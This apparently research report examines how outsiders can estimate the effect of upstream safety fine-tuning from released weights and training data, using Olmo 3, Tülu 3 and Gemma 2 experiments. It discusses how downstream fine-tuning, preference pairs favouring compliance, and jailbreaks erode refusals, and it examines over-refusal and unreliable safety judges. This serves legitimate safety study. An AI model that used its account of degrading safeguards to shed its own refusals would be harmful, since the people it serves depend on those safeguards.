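# Recovering the Effects of Upstream Safety Fine-Tuning from Public Model Weights and Data

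## What developers release and what they keep back

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests or handle them without doing damage. Many of the companies and research institutes that do this release the finished model for anyone to download, but few release the training examples, and fewer still release the model versions from before and after each training step. Outside researchers have therefore begun to estimate what the safety training did by measuring how the downloadable models behave and using whatever data is public.

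The upstream developer is the organisation that trains and releases a general-purpose model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone, from an individual to a large corporation, who modifies another party's model by further training or other means.

### From base model to aligned model

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer or decline questions.

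Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good running example because Ai2 published almost everything about it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering material, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that include many long documents. They deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the middle phase to prepare the model for later training. So a base model is not quite a blank starting point, and this may be true for safety too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that text about AI in the training corpus can cause good or bad behaviour.

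Everything after this is post-training, which usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. A safety example here pairs an unsafe question with a safe response, which typically declines it. Preference training adds a worse answer to each example. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety example at this stage as a triplet of question, safe response and unsafe response, with training making the model favour the safe one. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers train for safety at this stage through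 their choice of prompts and scoring rule, which might give points for refusing a request for a weapon recipe.

Preference training and reinforcement learning share a mathematical form, which Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write out. Both reward some answers over others, and both usually penalise the model for drifting away from where it started. Let π0(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r(x,y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. The best attainable model is then

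π\*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

After training, an answer's probability is its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward. If the penalty weight β is 1 and a refusal earns 2 points more than a compliant answer, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. The result therefore depends on the starting model. With this reward, a base model that refuses one time in ten would end up refusing about 45% of the time, while one that refuses one time in a thousand would end up at about 0.7%. Real training only approximates this formula, and some developers drop the penalty, as Ai2 did in the RL stage of Olmo 3.

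A model that has gone through post-training is an aligned model; developers often label it "instruct" or "chat".

### The change in the weights

Write θ0 for the weights of the base model and θA for the weights of the aligned model. The weight difference is

Δ = θA − θ0

and it has one entry for every parameter. A weight that starts at 0.120 and ends at 0.118 contributes an entry of −0.002. Anyone who holds both models can compute Δ exactly. The hard part is interpretation, since Δ is the result of all post-training at once, of which safety fine-tuning is only a share.

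The path between the endpoints may also be longer than the names suggest. Ai2 trained two main kinds of aligned model from the same base: Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The Instruct models do not start from the base. Their supervised fine-tuning begins from the Think model after its own supervised stage, because Ettinger and colleagues found that this improved benchmark results. For Instruct, then, the difference is a sum of four steps:

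Δ = (θ_Think-SFT − θ0) + (θ_Instruct-SFT − θ_Think-SFT) + (θ_DPO − θ_Instruct-SFT) + (θA − θ_DPO)

Someone with only θ0 and θA can compute the total, but needs the intermediate checkpoints, the copies of the weights that Ai2 saved along the way, to compute each term separately.

Many downstream developers leave the original weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added numbers. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and, for example, 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Only B and A change in training, and together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The fine-tuned matrix differs from the original by BA, so a developer who publishes the adapter also publishes the weight difference. The adapter's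 rank, here 16, limits how many independent directions the change can take.

### Four states of release

How much an outsider can reconstruct of the effects of safety fine-tuning depends on what the developer released. The label "open" is a poor guide because it usually means only that people can download the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The European Open Source AI Index is more useful because it assesses base-model data, fine-tuning data and base weights separately.

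The most limited open releases contain only aligned weights. Ettinger and colleagues cite Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B as a model without a released base. Outsiders can query such a model but have no base weights, θ0, to subtract from its weights. Extra training late in development creates the same problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that Mistral released Large 4 in October 2026 after three more weeks of training, which raised its coding and cyber-defence scores. Outsiders cannot compute what else such training changed unless the developer also releases the weights from before it.

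Some developers release the base weights along with the aligned weights. Alibaba did this for the smaller Qwen 3 8B, so computing Δ, the difference between the two, takes a few lines of code. But Alibaba has not published the training data, and outsiders must still infer what caused the change.

The release of Tülu 3 405B also includes its post-training data. Ai2 built the model in 2025 on the base weights of Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining data Meta has not released. In its December newsletter, Ai2 (2025) called it the first use of a fully open post-training recipe at the largest scale. Outsiders can read each safety example and could, in principle, repeat the training without those examples, though few could afford to do so at 405 billion parameters. Ai2 was a downstream developer relative to Meta and is an upstream developer to anyone who adapts Tülu.

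The fullest releases also include the pretraining data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 released Olmo 3 this way in November 2025 and an improved version, 3.1, in December. Ettinger and colleagues also count Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as fully open. Ai2 has since extended the approach to other designs, such as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid, announced in March 2026 (Ai2, 2026). In November 2026 it released Olmicro, five small models with checkpoints from throughout training, explaining that researchers often have only the final weights.

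The largest recent project of this kind is K2-Horizon, six models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. It is also a reason to check such releases item by item. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, noted the day after the September launch that the promised training data was still missing. By November, Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, listed pretraining data among the released material, together with logs, code and checkpoints from every training stage. The abstract does not mention post-training data or safety examples, which matter more for recovering the effects of safety fine-tuning than the 22 trillion tokens of pretraining text.

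### The safety data in Olmo 3

Ai2 calls its post-training data Dolci. The safety category draws on three public collections of prompts that Ai2 had already used for Tülu 3. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should decline or answer with qualifications, not all of them dangerous. WildGuardMix mixes harmful and harmless prompts, and WildJailbreak includes disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Ettinger and colleagues give counts for each collection, and the table shows the total.

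| Dolci training set | Safety prompts | All prompts | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT (32B) | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
| Think DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Think RL | no safety category | 104,869 | – |
| Instruct SFT | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Instruct DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Instruct RL | no safety category | 171,950 | – |

The 32-billion-parameter Think model's largest gain in safety came during reinforcement learning, the stage for which the table lists no safety data. On Ai2's safety tests, the model scored 64.8 after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after 750 steps of RL. Ai2 then continued the same RL run to 2,300 steps, and the score rose to 83.6. The extra steps took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) announcement. The RL prompts cover mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. The model that graded open-ended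 chat answers may have favoured careful ones, or some safety prompts may have been included in the chat prompts that Ai2 took from Tülu 3.

To make the preference data for the Think models, Ai2 had a strong model (Qwen 3 32B) write every preferred answer and a weak one (Qwen 3 0.6B) write every rejected answer, whatever the prompt. It built many of the Instruct pairs the same way. Because these pairs contrast a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's, a pair based on a harmful prompt can easily reward a capable answer that complies over a clumsy one that refuses. Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, found that training on Dolci's preference data left a model easier to jailbreak (trick into harmful answers) than it had been after SFT. Ai2 (2026) reports in *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* that Goodfire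 traced part of the decline to individual pairs in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. Ai2's own safety scores fit this finding for the 32B Instruct model, which fell from 92.1 after SFT to 88.9 after DPO, but not for the 7B version, which rose from 89.5 to 89.9 and fell only during reinforcement learning, to 87.6.

To trace the decline to particular preference pairs, Goodfire needed not only the weights but also the preferred and rejected responses, the checkpoint from before preference training, and a recipe it could rerun with changes. *Alignment Pretraining* also used Ai2's data to repeat the SFT and DPO stages, but left out reinforcement learning. It used about 150,000 preference pairs, well below the total in the table. Ai2 itself tuned the size of the preference set, so even with this release, the published pool may not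 match the data used to train a given checkpoint.

### Who needs the estimate

A downstream developer choosing between two open models may find that both refuse the same share of harmful test prompts. The choice then depends on where the refusals come from, because the developer plans to train the model further, for example on medical conversations, and this can weaken safety behaviour. Williams and colleagues warn that downstream developers who know too little about the original model may be unable to identify or reduce the risks of their own modifications. The upstream developer cannot foresee every modification.

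If an adapted model gives advice on acquiring chemical weapons, auditors cannot tell from its answers alone whether the upstream developer never trained it to refuse, the refusal training was too weak to matter, or the downstream developer overrode that training. The responsible party and the appropriate remedy depend on which explanation is true.

Researchers who study how firms divide safety work are interested in what that division means for regulation. Rules aimed at upstream developers will cover most of the risk if those developers do most of the safety work, but will miss a good deal of it if downstream developers routinely add to that work or remove it. Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will have to require upstream developers to guard against downstream modification, and think direct rules for downstream developers may also be warranted. To judge how much of each is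 needed, a regulator would want to know what the upstream work achieves, but for most models only the upstream developer has the records that would show this.

How much of a released model's handling of harmful requests comes from its developer's safety fine-tuning, and how well can an outsider estimate that from public weights and data?

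## Deciding which effect is to be recovered

The effect of safety fine-tuning can mean at least four different things, and a good estimate of one can be a bad estimate of another. All four require a measure of behaviour, so let R(θ) be the share of harmful test prompts that a model with weights θ refuses. R also depends on the prompts, the judge that labels the answers and how the model is run, so these have to stay the same. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that switching on the written-out reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%, with no change in the weights.

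### Four target quantities

The total effect is the change in behaviour from the base model to the aligned model:

T = R(θA) − R(θ0)

Anyone who can run both the base model and the final model can measure the total effect. When a test counts unsafe answers or successful attacks instead of refusals, a fall counts as a positive effect. Latif and colleagues tested twelve 7-billion-parameter checkpoints of Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. Their judge labelled 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe and 3.9% of the final Instruct model's, a total effect of 35.1 points. The total effect was 25.6 points on a second benchmark, AILuminate. The sign of a single training stage's effect can also depend on the test. Latif and colleagues found that DPO raised the Think model's unsafe rate, but the same stage improved the model's safety score from 23.4 to 27.5 on the disguised harmful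 requests that Ettinger and colleagues used.

The safety effect compares the aligned model with the one that the same post-training would have produced without the safety examples. Writing θN for the weights of that second model,

S = R(θA) − R(θN)

A regulator who asks what the upstream developer's safety work achieves is asking for S. S is harder to define than T, because θN usually does not exist and "without the safety examples" is ambiguous. Safety datasets often include harmless requests, which keep the model from refusing too much. In *AgentAlign* (2025), a study of safety training for models that carry out tasks, removing the harmful requests from the training set returned harm scores almost to those of the starting model, while removing the harmless requests led to more refusals of ordinary tasks. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), adding only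 100 harmless examples also sharply reduced unnecessary refusals, and attacks still succeeded only 4.0% to 7.3% of the time. Anyone who reports a safety effect therefore has to say whether the harmless examples are also left out.

The form of the safe answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that contain only a refusal, only the reasons for refusing, or both. Models trained on reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

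The transformation is a rule F that turns the weights before fine-tuning into the weights after it:

θA = F(θ0)

For a single pair of models, "add Δ" is such a rule and fits perfectly, but infinitely many other rules do too. If a weight goes from 0.120 to 0.118, "subtract 0.002" and "multiply by 0.983" both fit. For another model whose corresponding weight is 0.300, the two rules give 0.298 and 0.295. F is worth recovering mainly for its use on other models, and one pair provides no evidence about which rule works on them. A rule fitted to base and aligned models also describes the effects of all post-training, not just safety training. To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers would need pairs that differ only in their safety data.

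The surviving effect is what remains of the safety effect after a downstream developer trains the model further. If D stands for that training,

S_D = R(D(θA)) − R(D(θN))

Both models receive the same downstream training. Comparing the aligned model before and after D is simpler, but it measures the change due to D, not how much of the safety effect remains. Suppose the aligned model's refusal rate falls from 90% to 50% after training on medical conversations. If the model without safety data would also refuse 50% of requests after the same training, none of the safety effect remains, whereas if it would refuse 10%, 40 percentage points remain.

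### Why one pair of models is not enough

If a base model refuses 10% of harmful prompts and the aligned model refuses 90%, the total effect is 80 percentage points. The safety effect is 60 points if post-training without safety data would have produced a model that refuses 30%, but only 20 points if that model would have refused 70%. An outsider with only the released pair sees 10% and 90% in both cases, so they cannot tell which is true. Since the refusal rate without safety data could be anything from 0 to 100%, the safety effect could be anything from −10 to 90 points.

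Having the weights as well as the refusal rates does not remove the problem. The weight difference splits into two parts,

Δ = (θN − θ0) + (θA − θN)

where the second bracket is the safety component. Subtracting the released files gives the left-hand side exactly, but every conceivable θN satisfies the equation. A weight that fell by 0.002 may have fallen by 0.005 because of general training and risen by 0.003 because of safety training.

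Experiments show that general training can make a model less safe, so we cannot narrow the range by capping the safety effect at the total effect. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on general examples, safety examples or an equal mixture. They did this once with reasoning written by the model itself and once with reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the average success rate of harmful requests and jailbreaks, in per cent. The last column shows the safety effect in percentage points, which is the "general only" rate minus the "both" rate.

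| Model, source of reasoning | Base | General only | Safety only | Both | Safety effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, own | 30.4 | 26.3 | 18.7 | 17.2 | 9.1 |
| 1.7B, Claude | 30.4 | 37.3 | 8.0 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| 4B, own | 34.1 | 13.6 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 2.8 |
| 4B, Claude | 34.1 | 29.1 | 26.8 | 22.8 | 6.3 |
| 8B, own | 25.4 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 12.6 | −1.0 |
| 8B, Claude | 25.4 | 20.4 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 9.9 |

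The two 1.7B rows are a real version of the refusal example. Both models start at 30.4% and end at 17.2%, but the safety effect is 9.1 points in one and 20.1 in the other. The 20.1 points exceed the total effect of 13.2 because general training on Claude's reasoning made that model easier to attack, and the safety examples also reversed that increase.

Using another public model in place of θN is also risky. Ai2 trained its RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo 3 base model, on different kinds of task. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues measured unsafe rates of 10.3% for the model trained on instruction following, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general chat. The estimated safety effect in Olmo 3 Instruct is therefore 6.4 percentage points if the instruction-following model replaces θN, but 51.8 points if the general-chat model does. None of these models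 is a version of Instruct trained without the safety data, and Latif and colleagues warn that differences between such checkpoints do not isolate a cause.

### Interaction with the rest of post-training

Even if all the models are available, there may be no single share of the total attributable to safety data. When Qwen3 4B learned from its own reasoning, safety examples alone cut attack success by 24.2 points, from 34.1% to 9.9%. When the training data already included general examples, adding safety examples cut it by only 2.8 points, from 13.6% to 10.8%. S is the smaller number because it measures what would have changed if the developer had left out the safety examples and kept everything else. Someone who wants to know what a base model can learn from those examples needs the larger number.

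Some of this gap arises only because we measure the effect in percentage points. In the formula given earlier for preference training and reinforcement learning, rewards from two sources add inside the exponent, so each source multiplies the odds of refusal by its own factor. Suppose safety and general training each multiply the odds by 9. A base model that refuses half of all harmful prompts will refuse 90% after either kind of training and 98.8% after both. Safety training therefore adds 40 points if it comes first and about 9 if it comes second, although it multiplies the odds by 9 in both cases.

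This does not fully explain the Qwen3 4B result. Multiplying the separate effects on the odds predicts 3.2% attack success with both kinds of data, well below the 10.8% that Zhao and colleagues measured. Dilution may explain some of the gap. The training sets held about 10,000 examples, so the mixture probably contained fewer safety examples than the pure safety set. Small differences in the table are weak evidence. With at most 300 prompts per benchmark, the −1.0 for the 8B model is within sampling error.

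Data unrelated to safety can make a model less safe. When Ai2 removed WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, from the supervised data in *Tulu 3* (2024), the average safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2. To find the individual examples that reduce safety, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, calculated the direction in which training on each of the 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 set would move a small model's weights. They then discarded the 20% of examples whose directions best matched those of known unsafe answers, and trained three small models on the rest.

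Averaged over three training runs, the success rate of attacks with an automatically optimised suffix fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen3 1.7B, from 38% to 30% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 48% to 41% for Olmo 2 1B. Discarding the fifth of the data that a language model rated least safe hardly helped, with rates of 47.3%, 39% and 46%. Many of the examples that Reddy and colleagues discarded were arithmetic stories and simple coding tasks. A developer can therefore make a model safer by leaving out ordinary-looking data, and S would not include this contribution.

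The effect of safety training also depends on when it happens. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the same reasoning data at two different stages. Attack success was 22.8% when they used the data in ordinary fine-tuning, but 7.5% when they used it in an extra phase between pretraining and fine-tuning. Some developers may start safety training even earlier. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes adding refusals and rewritten unsafe text to the pretraining data. Keeping only the safest text, without these additions, raised attack success from 38.8% to 43.8% after later fine-tuning on mathematics problems. If a developer trains for safety this early, θ0 already contains part of the effect, and neither T nor S will include that part.

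### Releases that would settle it

The most direct remedy is for the developer to publish θN, and Ai2 has done so for one stage of one model. Its downloadable *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-no-safety-data* went through the supervised stage of Tülu 3 without the safety datasets. *Tulu 3* reports that leaving them out lowered the safety average by 18.4 points, from 93.1 to 74.7. Other abilities changed little, with the score on grade-school mathematics going from 76.2 to 76.9 and the score on instruction following from 72.8 to 71.0. Anyone can also subtract this model's weights from those of the version trained with the safety datasets to get the safety component of this stage.

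That component does not cover the finished Tülu 3 8B, which then went through preference training and reinforcement learning. To supply θN for the final model, Ai2 would have to put the no-safety version through those stages too. The 74.7 also needs careful reading because "no safety data" means only that no dataset collected for safety was included. The remaining data includes conversations answered by commercial models, and those answers may well include refusals.

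If the developer does not publish θN, outsiders can train it themselves, provided they have the starting weights, the complete data with the safety examples marked, the code and the settings. The compute required depends on the size of the model. The supervised stage of Tülu 3 took 192 GPU-hours for the 8B model (32 GPUs for six hours) and 3,200 GPU-hours for the 70B model (64 GPUs for 50 hours).

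### Gemma 2 with and without safety data

Because the training pipelines of most aligned models are not public, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built their own. They trained Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on 52,000 instruction-following conversations mixed with none, 1,000, 5,000 or all of about 7,700 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful prompt with the response of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, typically a refusal. They then trained the results further on one of four downstream datasets:

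- SAMSum, about 16,000 chat conversations with summaries
- Alpaca, 52,000 general instructions
- 100 harmless questions that ask for lists
- 100 harmful requests with harmful answers

An automatic classifier labelled the models' answers to a separate set of harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of the 9B model's answers that the classifier judged unsafe. The 1,000 and 5,000 examples in this table were selected at random.

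| Gemma 2 9B | None | 1,000 | 5,000 | All | Effect of all, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 61.3 | 17.7 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 53.0 |
| After SAMSum | 85.0 | 59.0 | 63.7 | 52.3 | 32.7 |
| After Alpaca | 78.3 | 81.3 | 66.3 | 63.0 | 15.3 |
| After list questions | 71.3 | 59.7 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 13.3 |
| After harmful examples | 86.3 | 52.7 | 86.3 | 89.7 | −3.3 |

Since the models in the "None" column serve as θN, the last column gives the safety effect S in its first row and the surviving effect S_D in the others. A safety effect of 53 points shrinks to 33 after training on summaries and disappears after 100 harmful examples. The 2B model began with a similar effect, 49.7 points, which shrank with training on either Alpaca (to 10.7) or SAMSum (to 3.3). It is puzzling that, after the harmful examples, the 9B model with 1,000 safety examples was far safer than the one with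 all 7,700. Two other selections of 1,000 examples gave much the same result, so Hsiung and colleagues may have run the 1,000-example group differently.

They mainly wanted to know which safety examples last. To compare a safety example with a downstream dataset, they fed both through a chat model without safety training and recorded its internal state at the last token as a vector. They then averaged the cosine similarity between the safety example's vector and those of the downstream examples, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They built safety sets from the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar examples, and others from the least similar.

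In all 16 Gemma comparisons, the model whose safety data was less similar to the downstream data gave fewer unsafe answers after downstream training. The gaps ranged from 1.3 to 20.0 points and averaged 7.3. The scores are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests 300 test prompts and a sampling error of about 4 points on each gap. Several gaps are smaller than that, but all 16 are unlikely to favor the same side by chance. The pattern also held in 15 of 16 comparisons with Llama 2 and all four with Qwen3 0.6B. Hsiung and colleagues suspect that similar data activates the same internal pathways, so downstream training overwrites the weights that encode safety.

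They present this as a result about durability. For Gemma, however, much of the advantage was there before any downstream training, as the gaps between the most and least similar sets show:

| Model | Safety examples | Gap before, in points | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

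The gap clearly opened during downstream training only for the 2B model with 1,000 examples. The two kinds of 2B model started almost equally safe, averaging 41.7% and 39.7% unsafe answers, but after SAMSum they averaged 88.3% and 68.3%. In this case, a good estimate of the safety effect before downstream training would not have predicted the effect that remained afterward. In the other three cases, the less similar examples had already produced a safer model, and its lead then stayed about the same or shrank.

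### What a rerun can and cannot show

Rerunning a recipe with and without the safety examples measures their effect within that recipe. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds shows how much of the difference is due to chance. Whether the result applies to the developer's own model depends on how closely the rerun follows the original training. A first check is whether a rerun that includes the safety data behaves like the released model. Hsiung and colleagues' imitation of Llama 2 7B chat gave 3.3% unsafe answers, close to the 0.0% for Meta's original, but it had been trained to copy the original's own answers in a single supervised stage. Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge that this may not reflect the several stages of a commercial pipeline. Two models that behave alike may also respond differently to further training.

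Small differences in software can change how much the safety data counts. While developing Tülu 3, Ai2 traced a gap in performance to the way common training code averages the loss. Some setups gave every example equal weight, while others gave every token equal weight. A 20-token refusal counts as much as a 2,000-token mathematics solution when examples are weighted equally, but only a hundredth as much when tokens are. Someone who retrains on the published data with the wrong averaging could easily get a different safety effect.

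Even following the training recipe exactly does not reproduce the original weights. Three runs of the Tülu 3 70B supervised stage, identical except for the random seed, averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 across all benchmarks, and Ai2 kept the best run. Subtracting a rerun without safety data from the released model therefore mixes the effect of the safety data with the effects of the random seed and the developer's selection. Training new models with and without the safety data, using the same seed, gives a cleaner comparison, though the result then describes the recipe rather than the released model.

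A rerun also doesn't show what the developer would have released if it had never collected safety data. Ai2 chose its mixture by adding and removing datasets and testing the results, and it might have chosen different chat data if the safety scores had been different. An ablation excludes such adjustments by design, because it removes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed.

Developers face a milder version of the problem. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI compared training a model to refuse with training it to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. It tested a pair of experimental models that differed only in this training, and two commercial models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, that also differed in architecture, data and general ability. The two comparisons showed broadly similar patterns. This is some reason to trust a controlled rerun to show the direction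 of an effect, but only the controlled pair can measure how much the safety training contributed, and that measurement applies to the experimental models rather than the commercial ones.

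## Measuring the behaviour before explaining it

The total, safety and surviving effects are all differences between values of R, the refusal rate, so any error in measuring R affects the estimates. More data averages out some of this error, but not systematic mistakes in labelling the answers.

### From prompts to a rate

A safety benchmark is a fixed list of prompts with a rule for labelling the answers. SORRY-Bench, which Latif and colleagues ran on the Olmo 3 checkpoints, has 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories, including insults, fake news, terrorism and unqualified legal advice. It comes with a judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on 2,640 human-labelled pairs of requests and answers. The judge outputs 1 if the answer gives real help with the harmful request and 0 otherwise. The share of 1s is the rate of harmful compliance. The share of 0s is only approximately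 the refusal rate, because some answers neither decline nor help.

The same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. How much its answers vary depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four aligned models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. Requests involving copyrighted text were by far the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable, so a benchmark's mix of topics affects the noise in its results as well as their average.

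Even at temperature 0, the labels changed for 5% to 12% of prompts. Rounding in GPU arithmetic probably explains much of this, but the judge contributes too. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but for nine of these prompts the judge didn't give all five answers the same label.

Two judges can also differ consistently. Larsen had both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label about 35,000 answers. The refusal rate was 87.0% with Llama as judge and 80.4% with Claude. In *MUSE* (2026), the compliance rate on 190 conversation turns was 12.1% with GPT-4o as judge and 4.7% with GPT-5.2.

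A little algebra shows when this matters. Suppose the judge flags a share a of the truly harmful answers and, by mistake, a share b of the harmless ones. If the true harmful rate is h, the measured rate is

a·h + b·(1 − h) = b + (a − b)·h

If a judge flags a fraction a = 0.90 of responses that show the behaviour and b = 0.05 of those that don't, a true fall from 40% to 10% is measured as a fall from 39% to 13.5%. The measured effect is 25.5 points instead of 30, which is tolerable and can be corrected if someone has checked the judge against human labels. But this assumes that a and b are the same for both models. If b is higher for one of them, the judge can produce a difference between two equally safe models.

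Attacks can also change a judge's error rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 6,442 answers and finds that the judges do only slightly better than chance on average under adversarial attack. A jailbreak that a judge marks as successful may therefore not have produced a harmful answer.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on any list of harmful prompts. Testers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the rate at which a model declines harmless requests, usually ones that resemble harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. *OR-Bench* (2024) provides 80,000 such prompts and a harder subset of 1,000, along with 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answer everything.

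Across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03, though with so few models the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and the model with the lowest rate, DeepSeek-R1-7B, complied with 29.71% of harmful requests.

An estimate of what safety fine-tuning did should include both the change in compliance with harmful prompts and the change in refusal of harmless ones (over-refusal). If training cuts harmful compliance by 30 points and leaves over-refusal unchanged, it has taught the model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If over-refusal also rises by 30 points, the model may just have become more reluctant to answer. Some developers report both rates, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

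### 150 checkpoints

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how far a safety score moves when a downstream developer changes nothing of substance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each and no safety questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds, which set the random choices in training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data), for a total of 100 checkpoints. They got another 50 by training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions.

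The checkpoints were tested on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts and scored with the benchmark's own judge. Fine-tuning on the original datasets raised harmful compliance in every case, and more epochs either raised it further or left it at the higher level. The size of the increase was much less certain. In the most extreme case, after four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of the harmful requests, depending on the seed. Repeated tests of a single checkpoint at temperature 0.7 also gave different scores, and the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

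The Llama checkpoints were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single checkpoint could have shown the opposite. Fraser and colleagues saw no clear effect of temperature for Mistral. Training Llama on its own answers did much less damage than training it on the human-written ones, so most of the harm came from the content or format of the data rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

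Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but the download links in their footnotes lead to the base versions. This limits what the experiment shows about lost safety training, because the base versions would have had little safety fine-tuning to lose. The result about seeds does not depend on which versions they used.

### When the judge misreads the answer

Much of the same team, at Canada's National Research Council, then examined the judge and the benchmark in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned four aligned Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets. For four of the datasets, they could check the answers automatically, so they knew whether each model had learned its task. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources and judged the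 responses mainly with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies content as safe or unsafe.

Unsafe rates measured with Llama Guard can overstate how much fine-tuning harmed a model's safety. Among the checkpoints with the best task accuracy, fine-tuning on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, raised the measured unsafe rate from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3 8B. But these models had learned to answer with a single letter and often did so when asked for something harmful, and Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe. Similarly, a Llama model fine-tuned on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled that reply unsafe.

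In the formula above, fine-tuning had raised b, the rate of false alarms. Testing more prompts would only have made the wrong estimate look more precise. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model (they used GPT-2), and incoherent answers tend to score high. Single-letter answers can be hard to assess this way, so it also makes sense to read a sample of the answers.

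Conclusions also depended on the benchmark and the judge when the answers were coherent. After fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on 500 harmful prompts from BeaverTails. For Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness according to Llama Guard often fell between the first and last epochs, while compliance according to the SORRY-Bench judge rose. The two judges measure different things, since a model can respond to a harmful request with general, harmless information.

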